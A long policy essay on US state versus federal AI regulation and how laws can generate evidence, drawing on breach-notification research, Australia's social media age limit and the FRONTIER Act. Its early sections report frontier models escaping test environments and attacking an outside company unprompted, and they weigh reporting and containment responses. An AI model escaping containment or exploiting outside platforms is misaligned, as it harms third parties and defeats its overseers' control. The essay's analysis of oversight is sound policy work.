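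In either case, legislators had defined reportable incidents before they knew what a serious failure would look like, and their definition kept the state from requiring a report on the first big failure. A law meant to close an evidence gap can therefore leave it open. A duty to report near misses, such as any escape from a test environment, would have avoided this problem.

The public has learned little from the incident reports so far. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If the state keeps its narrow reading, the summary could list few incidents or none, and readers might wrongly conclude that frontier models rarely escape. A low official count could give the public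 the same "false sense of security" that Newsom had warned SB 1047 could create.

Voluntary disclosure has revealed more, but OpenAI decided how much. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A lawmaker deciding whether to require audits would want to know both.

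Illinois is trying to get such answers through audits. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the state's law as modeled on those of California and New York. The law also requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, before California had published any results from its own law. Governor Pritzker signed it only in July, so there is little to learn from it yet. Unless auditors have an outside standard to apply, they could find that a company keeps its promises even if those promises are too weak.

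### What changed after the incidents

After models escaped and attacked another company, several people and organizations changed their positions. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

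The resulting recommendations, which are still proposals, came out in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that California, rather than AI companies, should set baseline standards. It calls for independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

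Newsom's shift is the best evidence for the critics' fourth premise. He demanded empirical evidence in 2024, and when some arrived he moved toward the stricter rules he had rejected. If he had known in 2024 what he knew in 2026, he might well have signed a tougher law. But Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it, and Khanna said that federal regulation would be better. More data might not have changed their choice.

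The episode also looks like an availability cascade, because a few dramatic cases changed the debate within months and nobody knew how common such cases were. But one case is enough to show that AI models can break out of a test and attack an outside company without being told to. That case supports better containment and a duty to report escapes. It is much weaker support for a cap on recursive self-improvement, which is a different danger and needs its own evidence.

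*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. So far, the evidence known to have driven California's proposals has come from Hugging Face, outside investigators and companies' voluntary disclosures. Officials may have learned more from confidential reports, but the public can't tell. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. That count is hard to interpret without the number of tests run, which SB 53 doesn't require any company to report. Thirty escapes in 100 tests would suggest that companies can't contain their models, while thirty in a million would suggest that containment usually works.

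## The case for piecemeal lawmaking, and how separate laws can teach

Some defenders of piecemeal lawmaking accept that legislators know too little about AI but still want them to act. In their view, lawmakers learn by making a small change, watching what happens and correcting it. This argument is much older than AI, and it depends on someone tracking the results.

### Small steps and state laboratories

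The philosopher Karl Popper named the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. A piecemeal reformer fights the most urgent evils one at a time instead of pursuing an ideal people will never agree on. Every reform has unforeseen effects. If the reform is small, the damage is limited and people have a fair chance of working out what caused it. A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change had which effect, and officials who have staked their power on the plan have a reason to silence anyone who reports a failure.

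Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, thought officials had little choice but to make policy in small steps. The textbook method, he wrote in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), requires them to rank all their values, list every option and predict every consequence, which nobody can do for a complicated problem. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. They overlook important consequences, but the people who suffer those consequences object, and the next small change can deal with the objection. Lindblom conceded that officials who work this way may miss an excellent policy because no earlier step led toward it.

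In the United States, people who make this argument usually quote Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes state AI laws in much the same terms.

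Defenders of separate AI laws can draw four claims from these writers: small mistakes are easy to undo, local lawmakers know local conditions, victims get help sooner, and differing rules let people compare results.

Lawmakers can correct a mistake only if they notice it. New York City has enforced its hiring law since 2023 and still can't tell whether it reduces discrimination, so the city council has no clear reason to repeal it or keep it. Some harms are also permanent. A legislature can't reverse a teenager's death by amending a chatbot law, or recall a dangerous frontier model that a developer has already published for anyone to download. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work well only when current policy is mostly satisfactory and problems change slowly, because past experience is then a good guide. AI changes quickly, and there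 is little past policy to build on.

Local knowledge helps most with local problems. New York City's officials are well placed to find out how the city's employers hire people, or why its own hotline misdirects complaints. But a legislator in Tennessee is no better placed than one in California to find out how a chatbot sold in both states replies to a suicidal user. The company that sells the chatbot has that information, and may be based in neither state.

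Separate laws bring help sooner. California already has a chatbot law, while Congress has passed nothing similar. The value of an early, imperfect law depends largely on how it affects the chances of getting a better one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an imperfect law would prevent 30 harms a year starting now, while a better law would take three years to write and then prevent 60 a year. Over ten years, waiting for the better law would prevent 7 × 60 = 420 harms, while passing the imperfect law now and replacing it after three years would prevent (3 × 30) + 420 = 510.

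But after passing the imperfect law, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest. If that leaves only an even chance of the better law, the expected total is 90 + 7 × 45 = 405, slightly worse than waiting. Passing the early law is still better than waiting if the better law has more than about a 57% chance. This comparison favors waiting because it assumes that a legislature that waits is certain to pass the better law, and Congress's record suggests otherwise. California's experience with frontier models is also encouraging, since the state went from SB 53 to proposals for much stricter rules in just over a year.

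### Why small steps need a record of results

The claim about comparing results matters most for the evidence gap, but differing rules alone don't make it true. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper's reformer proceeds by "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". A legislature that passes one law per harm follows this method only if it also checks the results.

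Piecemeal reforms, as Popper described them, could be national. His examples in *The Open Society* include health and unemployment insurance, which governments often organize for a whole country. By that standard, a single national office that counted AI harms would also be a piecemeal reform.

The psychologist Donald Campbell explained how to check a reform's results in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). One of his cases was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state recorded 324 traffic deaths in 1955 and 284 in 1956, after the crackdown began, and the governor credited the policy with saving 40 lives. But the governor had acted because 1955 was an unusually bad year, and more ordinary years tend to follow such years whatever the government does. Campbell looked at deaths over a longer period and in four neighboring states, which gave a much better idea of what would have happened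 without the crackdown.

This error is especially likely with AI laws because legislators often pass them after a cluster of shocking cases. If a state passes a law when cases are at a peak, the number will probably fall afterward even if the law has no effect, and the sponsors will probably take the credit.

Campbell also explained why governments avoid honest evaluation. Politicians usually have to promise that a reform will work to get it passed, so evidence that it failed would damage them. Campbell wanted them to commit to solving the problem rather than to a particular solution. For example, a governor could say that the state would try hourly reminders for young chatbot users for two years, and try something else if those failed. This is good advice, but opponents can easily attack a governor who follows it.

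Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories has the same gap, because it leaves a state free to try something new without requiring it to record the outcome or tell the other states.

### What breach-notification laws taught

Data breach notification laws are the best example of separate laws producing knowledge. In 2003 California became the first state to make companies tell people when someone had acquired their personal data without permission. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 more by the end of 2009, which left five without a law. Legislators expected the notices to reduce identity theft. People who received one could protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending them.

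Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, tested whether identity theft fell. They counted complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rather than breaches, because companies disclosed more breaches once the law required it, so even a successful law could appear to cause them. They got monthly complaint figures through a freedom of information request and grouped them into 16 half-years for each of the 50 states, which made 800 observations.

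They then used a differences-in-differences model, which accounted for each state's usual level of identity theft and for nationwide changes from one half-year to the next. In a simplified example with invented figures, complaints in Ohio rise from 1,000 to 1,100 after its law starts, while complaints in a similar state without a law rise from 1,000 to 1,170. The model would estimate that Ohio's law reduced complaints by about 6%, even though they rose. The researchers also adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other credit laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud.

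This method could mislead if the states with the worst identity theft had passed their laws first, but the researchers found no sign of that. The timing seems to have depended a lot on chance. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error, a news story on page three and an unrelated concern about digital signatures. Such accidents helped the research because they had nothing to do with how much identity theft a state had.

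A manuscript of the study reports an average reduction of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The published version gives 6.1%.

The result is more fragile than those figures suggest. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, as Schneier reported at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes that version's conclusion that the effect wasn't statistically significant. A legislator who read it in 2008 could reasonably have decided that the laws did very little. Even in the later manuscript, the estimate drops to about 4% and becomes only marginally significant when Romanosky and colleagues use complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total complaints. They found a significant fall about a year after a law took effect, but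 not at six months or from 18 months on. In one of their regressions, the reduction is mostly in more urban states, although their discussion reports no such pattern.

It is also unclear whether the 5.7% fall is in all identity theft or only in thefts caused by breaches. The manuscript's abstract refers to identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the data cover all identity theft, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. If breaches cause 30% of identity theft, the top of the abstract's range, then a 5.7% fall in the total means the laws prevented about 19% of the thefts they could have affected. That is possible, but it is a much bigger claim, and the manuscript also cites evidence that many people ignored the notices. For example, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

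Spillovers between states probably pushed the estimate in the other direction. The laws apply based on where the customer lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to notify them under California law. If it then improves its security, customers in states without a law benefit too, and the difference between states shrinks.

Econometricians have since shown that this type of model can go wrong when a law's effect grows or fades, because it partly compares states that adopt a law later with states that already have one. In a later article, presented in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Kesari used a newer method and also drew on differences between the laws. Kesari found that requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while basic notices to consumers did little. *Sound and Fury,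 Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

So two decades of separate laws have produced a plausible estimate and a useful hint about regulators. That is far more than anybody knows about the effects of any state AI law. Learning this much required favorable conditions. The states passed broadly similar laws on different dates, for reasons largely unrelated to theft rates, and identity theft is common enough, at roughly 240,000 complaints a year, for researchers to detect a change of a few percent.

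The most important condition was the complaint record. The FTC set up its identity theft clearinghouse in 1999, after Congress passed a law on the subject, and collected complaints in the same way from every state. No state had to build or pay for the clearinghouse, which avoided the free-rider problem. Comparing the states' separate laws therefore depended on measurements from a national agency. This means the best case for piecemeal lawmaking is also good evidence for the critics' view that lawmakers need shared data.

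### How well AI laws fit the pattern

Companion chatbot laws have staggered dates, as breach laws did, but they lack the similar wording and the common record of harm.

Elsewhere, the patchwork of AI laws is smaller and more uniform than critics tend to suggest. Most AI bills fail, relatively few of the laws that pass apply to private companies, and New York and Illinois closely followed California on frontier models. States have converged on privacy too. Kohler counts at least nineteen states that have adopted comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, most of which regulate automated decisions or profiling, often with requirements similar to those in the EU's GDPR.

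This uniformity weakens the complaint about compliance costs, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone learn. Researchers can estimate whether a rule works if states adopt it on different dates. If states instead adopt different rules on the same date, researchers can at best tell which version works better. The twelve companion chatbot laws differ in both content and timing, and twelve states are too few to reliably separate the effects of each. The frontier laws offer almost nothing to compare, because a developer generally releases the same model in every state. Critics probably overstate the burden of state AI laws, and defenders probably overstate how much can be learned from them.

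### Adding measurement to local rules

Legislators can design a law to produce the comparisons that breach laws produced by accident. In *Randomizing Law* (2011), the legal scholars Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue that governments should test laws the way researchers test medicines, by randomly choosing who comes under a new rule. If the rule will eventually apply to everyone, the government can randomly choose who comes under it first.

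Governments have occasionally done something close to this. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a thousand large stocks. It chose every third stock from a ranked list and kept the restriction on the others. Two years later, after studies had compared the two groups, it removed the restriction altogether. Stock exchanges already recorded every trade, so the commission didn't have to collect new data on the outcomes.

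Chatbot companies also record what happens on their products, so some chatbot rules would suit this approach. For instance, nobody knows whether reminding minors every hour that a chatbot isn't human would work better than reminding them every three hours, as California requires. A legislature could require companies to give hourly reminders to a randomly chosen half of their users who are minors for three months. Suppose 5% of minors normally spend more than four hours a day with the chatbot, and hourly reminders would cut this to 4.5% (invented figures). Researchers would need about 28,000 minors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the largest companies could easily supply that many.

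The test would measure time spent, which may have little to do with distress. The company would also be testing its own product, so outsiders would have to check how it assigned users and see the raw data. The method also fails for rules that work through groups. If an age limit removes a random half of a school class from an app, the other half's experience changes too. Researchers would then have to assign whole towns or regions, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

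An expiry date can force a legislature to review the evidence on a law, if there is any by then, but legislators may also renew the law without reviewing it. The effects of a temporary rule are also harder to measure, because a company that expects the rule to lapse may do the minimum and wait. The rule will then seem less effective than a permanent version would have been.

In *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, Perault and Brennen turn some of these ideas into model state bills. (Brennen is the Babwah Brennen whose center at New York University counts state AI laws.) They distinguish three kinds of trial. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products while the state relaxes existing rules. A policy experiment tests a new rule for a limited time in a controlled setting, and their child safety bill uses one to test a program for certifying age checks. A "policy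 product trial," which they propose for generative AI tools such as chatbots, tests new products and new rules together.

Their most detailed provisions appear in a sandbox bill on online violence. A platform could apply to test, for example, a new way of detecting posts that organize violence. If the state accepted the application, it wouldn't enforce certain laws on privacy, consumer protection, antitrust and publishers' liability against the tested product for 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension. An 11-member audit committee could demand data and would report to the legislature every year. Each company would have to file a final report within six months of finishing, and the program would expire after four years. Even with a full extension, a company admitted at the start would have to report by month 30, which leaves the legislature 18 months to read the results before the program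 ends.

The bill requires companies to describe their product's "impact" on online violence, but it sets no common measure of violence and requires no comparison group, which makes the results hard to compare. Participation is also voluntary, so the companies that take part may not be typical. Utah's AI law of 2024 created a similar program, the Learning Laboratory, which offers companies temporary relief from some rules while they test AI applications. Such programs can show that a product is workable and reveal unexpected problems, but they provide much weaker evidence about what would happen if every company had to follow the same rule.

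Dorf and Sabel proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). Local governments choose their own methods but must share their results with regional or national bodies, which compare them and pass on what works. Minimum standards rise as the best performers show what is possible. For companion chatbots, each of the twelve states could keep its own law while all twelve sent the same test messages to the same products and graded the replies the same way.

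This would be a form of coordinated governance, though the rules would stay local. It would preserve the local freedom that Brandeis valued and supply the record of results that Campbell wanted. But somebody would have to make the states report, including those whose laws are doing badly. The offshore oil regulators agreed on common measures without being forced to, but they are few and share a fairly narrow technical field.

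### Australia's age limit as a test

Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The law isn't about AI, but the GUARD Act would impose a similar limit on companion chatbots in the United States. Australia's law also has an official evaluation that began before the rule took effect, which AI laws usually lack.

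The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each in November and December 2025. It plans to follow them for two years and to link the answers of those who agree to school test results and medical records. The surveys also cover games, messaging and AI companions, so they could show children moving from social media to chatbots. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, before the law and about three months after it:

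| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who had used Pinterest, which eSafety had not classed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

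The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. On YouTube, account ownership dropped from 33.2% to 23.3% with no significant fall in use, probably because people can watch videos without an account. A regulator that counted only accounts would have greatly overestimated the law's effect. The figures on parents suggest that, as an unwelcome side effect, some children may now be using social media less openly.

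The survey is most useful for explaining why the law had so little effect. About half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The eSafety Commissioner concludes that nobody can judge the policy's effect on children yet, because the platforms haven't put it properly into practice. An evaluation that measured only children's wellbeing would have found little change and couldn't have explained it. The government was already moving toward stricter enforcement. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator said in March it was investigating five platforms, and that in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

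Showing what the law causes will be harder. It took effect across the whole country at once, so the official study has no comparison group of Australian children whom the law doesn't cover. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) says that the study will give stronger evidence that the law contributed to a change than that the law caused it. The evaluators plan to compare children who give up their accounts with those who keep them, but the two groups probably differed before the law, for example in how strict their parents were. The evaluators also expect about half of the sample to drop out at each wave, which would leave about 515 of the original 4,121 children after the surveys planned for 6, 12 and 24 months.

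The age limit also allows a comparison between teenagers just under 16, whom the law covers, and those just over 16. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, using regression discontinuity on answers from 408 teenagers three months after the law began. They found no clear difference at the threshold in daily use or time spent.

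But their sample was too small to find anything except a very large effect. They had planned for about 450 participants, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. They could easily have missed a gap of 10 points, which would still be a big success for such a law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which may reflect an effect of the law. Those age groups are broad, though, and teenagers' habits change with age anyway. The headline of the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) leaves out this uncertainty, but Barnes and colleagues describe the effects as seeming "limited although uncertain". They plan another survey for December 2026.

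Other governments are acting before the answer is known. Barnes and colleagues report that the United Kingdom announced a similar limit in June 2026, that France's National Assembly has passed one for children under 15, and that several other countries are considering proposals. Chatbot laws were copied early in the same way. The copying could still be useful, because countries that start later can serve as a comparison group for those that start earlier, but only if they ask children the same questions beforehand. Luke Wolfenden, who co-wrote the study, called for "timely and coordinated evaluation" in the title of an opinion piece that BMJ Group (2026) lists alongside the study.

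Australia shows that a country can pass a national law and measure its effects seriously. The government could also have kept a comparison group by phasing in the limit region by region over a few months. Platforms would have had to work out which region each user lived in, and children in the later regions would have had to wait for the limit to apply.

### What experiments cost

The clearest objection to a staged or random start is that it treats people differently only for the sake of learning. Better data will be little comfort to a parent whose child misses out on a protection by lot. The objection is weaker when nobody knows which of two rules is better, or when the state couldn't start everywhere at once anyway, but it is strong when lawmakers already have good reason to think a measure saves lives. A legislature should therefore not withhold crisis referrals from a random half of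 suicidal users, but it could test two wordings of the referral.

Sandboxes raise a different fairness problem, because the people exposed to the experiment may not know about it. The sandbox bill on online violence requires companies to tell consumers that a product is on trial and may put them at risk. But a statement in the terms of service or on a public blog qualifies as "clear and conspicuous" notice under the bill, even though very few users would see either.

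Learning from a law also takes years. Romanosky and colleagues published their estimate eight years after California's breach law took effect. Australia's final evaluation report isn't due until early 2028, but the law requires an official review within two years of taking effect, so the review may have to begin before the report is finished. Some effects the evaluators are looking for may take five to ten years to appear, and by then teenagers may be using very different products. For AI, this delay favors experiments on things that can change within weeks, such as how a chatbot replies or how long people use it, even though these are less directly related to the outcomes that matter most.

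Companies and users lose some legal certainty too. Breach laws had different triggers for notices and very different penalties, with maximum fines of $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, and a company with customers in many states had to follow all of them. A court can also end an experiment early. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges to Australia's age limit were due to be heard in November. Staggering the starting dates of a single rule would preserve more certainty than letting every state write its own. If a legislature published the text and all the dates in advance, companies would know what they had to do and when, and researchers would still have places to compare.

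## The case for a coordinated institution, and the objections

Researchers could compare the states' breach-notification laws because one federal agency counted complaints from every state in the same way. The United States has no comparable record of harm from AI, but several proposed institutions could create one. Most of the proposals combine central measurement, in which one body collects comparable data, with central rulemaking, in which one body decides what companies must do. A government can separate the two.

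### What the proposed bodies would collect

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments track AI as they already track inflation and traffic. Officials would test products on sale, follow research through published papers and standard tests, record cases of harm nationwide, and measure how fast each industry adopts AI. They want governments to continuously run tests like those already done on facial recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that several companies' systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities.

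The plan needs almost no new legal power, because officials would see only what an ordinary customer can see. The government could pay universities or companies to do some of the work, but it would set the goals and keep the core datasets, so that the people measuring AI worked closely with the people making policy. The plan could start with small pilots, and companies would find it hard to block.

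But the most useful data would stay with the companies. An official can send a chatbot a thousand messages about suicide and grade the replies, but can't find out how many real users send such messages. The government would know how the product behaves without knowing how many people it puts at risk. (Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that officials would be monitoring.)

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes getting more information from companies by making registration a condition of doing business. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would have to give a national registry the model's size and training data, the tests the developer has run, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The registry would keep the disclosures confidential,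 and its staff would use them to build expertise and work out whether the country needs further regulation.

Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business that failed to check a model's registration would face a penalty, much like an employer who fails to check that a new hire is allowed to work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others hadn't yet tested for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly stop businesses from using the models.

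If developers had to report only what they know to a registry, they would still have an incentive to avoid finding out about dangers. Wagner described the same incentive among makers of toxic products. The registry would at least show officials when a developer had never tested for a particular danger. Another limitation is that it would describe models rather than the people who use them. Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The number of registered agents could be used to calculate the rate of incidents per agent.

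The leaders of several AI companies prefer an industry body. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. An industry body could probably hire people who understand the models, and companies might tell it things they wouldn't tell a government.

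But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees and approves its work. Without similar legal authority and oversight, an AI body would depend on its members' consent, and a company with something to hide could leave or refuse to answer. Lawmakers would see the data only if the members agreed to share it. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight.

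Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They give it this wide remit because AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines and app stores that the United States never properly regulated. An agency with legal powers could demand test results and act on them itself, without an intermediary.

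They contrast this with the Trump administration's actions in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. An agency following ordinary procedures would usually have had to publish its reasons, and later rulemakers could have checked them.

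Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also urged institutional reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, data on how people use AI would matter at least as much as test results, and an office that only tested models would miss much of what lawmakers need to know.

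### The House draft and its successor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and license private auditors, according to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026).

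Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would check whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough, so a company couldn't pass by following a weak plan. CAISI would receive the audits. It would also receive reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audits and incident reports too.

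The draft's most thorough measurement provisions dealt with jobs. Federal statisticians would have to add questions about AI to existing national surveys. The Labor Department would have to publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations and later score the forecasts' accuracy in a public archive. Few AI proposals require officials to check their own predictions. The summary lists no similar requirements for harms to chatbot users.

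The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling".

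On July 23 the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which drops the provisions on job data. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors and receive the incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only through temporary orders that state their basis. The bill would bar the rest of the federal government, including the president, from restricting models on those grounds in any other way.

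The new bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It applies only to catastrophic risk and covers what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

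Its prospects are uncertain. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Congress rejected broader preemption twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, and congressional leaders later left it out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). The White House asked for preemption again in March 2026 and urged Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

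### What preemption would do to the evidence

The effect of preemption on evidence depends on whether anybody measures results:

| | Someone records the same results everywhere | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| States have different rules or starting dates | Researchers can estimate what a rule changed, as they did with breach laws | States learn little, though researchers may find usable records later |
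| One national rule starts everywhere at once | Officials can see the trend but struggle to explain it, as in Australia | Officials can't see the trend or explain it |

The defense bill proposal would have been worse for evidence than anything in the table. According to Axios, it would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal framework. The country would have lost those laws and the chance to compare them.

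The FRONTIER Act would deprive researchers of fewer comparisons, since the states' frontier laws offer little to compare. The bill also preserves state laws that protect minors, including those on self-harm content and age checks. States could keep most of their companion chatbot rules, which are more promising for research than the frontier laws.

However, states would lose the power to require different information from frontier developers. One state official read California's definition of a reportable incident as not covering the OpenAI models' escape from their test. Today California can amend that definition, and another state can write a better one, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties to report such events.

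The federal definition improves on California's in one way, by including "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and if the Under Secretary interpreted it narrowly, no state could require the reports that interpretation excluded. Still, every developer would report to one office under one definition, which would make the reports easier to compare than separate reports to three states.

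The June draft would also have ended a source of data by preempting a California law that makes developers of all sizes publish summaries of their training data. The federal reports that Trahan's office describes would have come only from frontier developers, and the listed contents of those reports don't include training data.

The draft also didn't guarantee funding. Its preemption would have taken effect automatically, but its $100 million a year was only an authorization, which permits spending without requiring it. Congress could have displaced the state laws and then left CAISI with $15 million. Even if Congress had provided the money, the authorization would have expired at about the same time as the preemption, when lawmakers would have needed evidence to decide what came next.

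A bill could suspend state laws only in years when Congress funds the measuring office at a set level and the office publishes the agreed data. It could also stagger the national rule's starting dates across the states to keep a comparison group.

### When to centralize

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of international organizations to develop criteria for centralizing governance. U.S. states differ from sovereign countries because Congress can overrule them, but most of the criteria still apply.

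A central body can deal with connected problems together. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with others called HFCs. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, but climate change was the subject of other treaties, and countries took decades to amend the protocol to cover them. AI rules could have similar side effects. An age limit on social media might send teenagers to companion chatbots, so there is good reason to measure related products together, even if different legislatures regulate them.

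Central bodies also save money. Cihon and colleagues note that fragmented organizations each have to pay for the same scarce machine-learning experts. Similarly, the ten states in the earlier example shared the cost of a study that none would have bought alone.

The main drawback of a coordinated institution is delay. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. Such negotiations are slow partly because each party wants to protect its own industries. Agreeing on what to count should be easier, since a shared definition doesn't force anyone to change a product. But companies will still fight definitions that make them look bad.

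A central body also faces a trade-off between including everyone and demanding much of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most binding duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Congress faces similar pressure. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" and stressed the need for a bill that could pass.

A weak national rule can do harm if it displaces stronger state rules. A short national list of things to measure avoids this problem if states can add to it. If every company had to report its number of users to a federal office, California could still ask for more information.

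Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad structure might be worse than fragmentation. Measuring chatbots' effects on young people would be a coherent task for such a body. A single office for hiring software, deepfakes and dangerous frontier models would need three kinds of expertise and might do none of the work well.

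### Objections to a central body

Companies may find one agency easier to influence than fifty. Cihon and colleagues accept that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, but add that many separate bodies can also favor powerful interests, because only large organizations can afford to send people to every meeting. A startup or a parents' group might have a better chance of being heard in one place.

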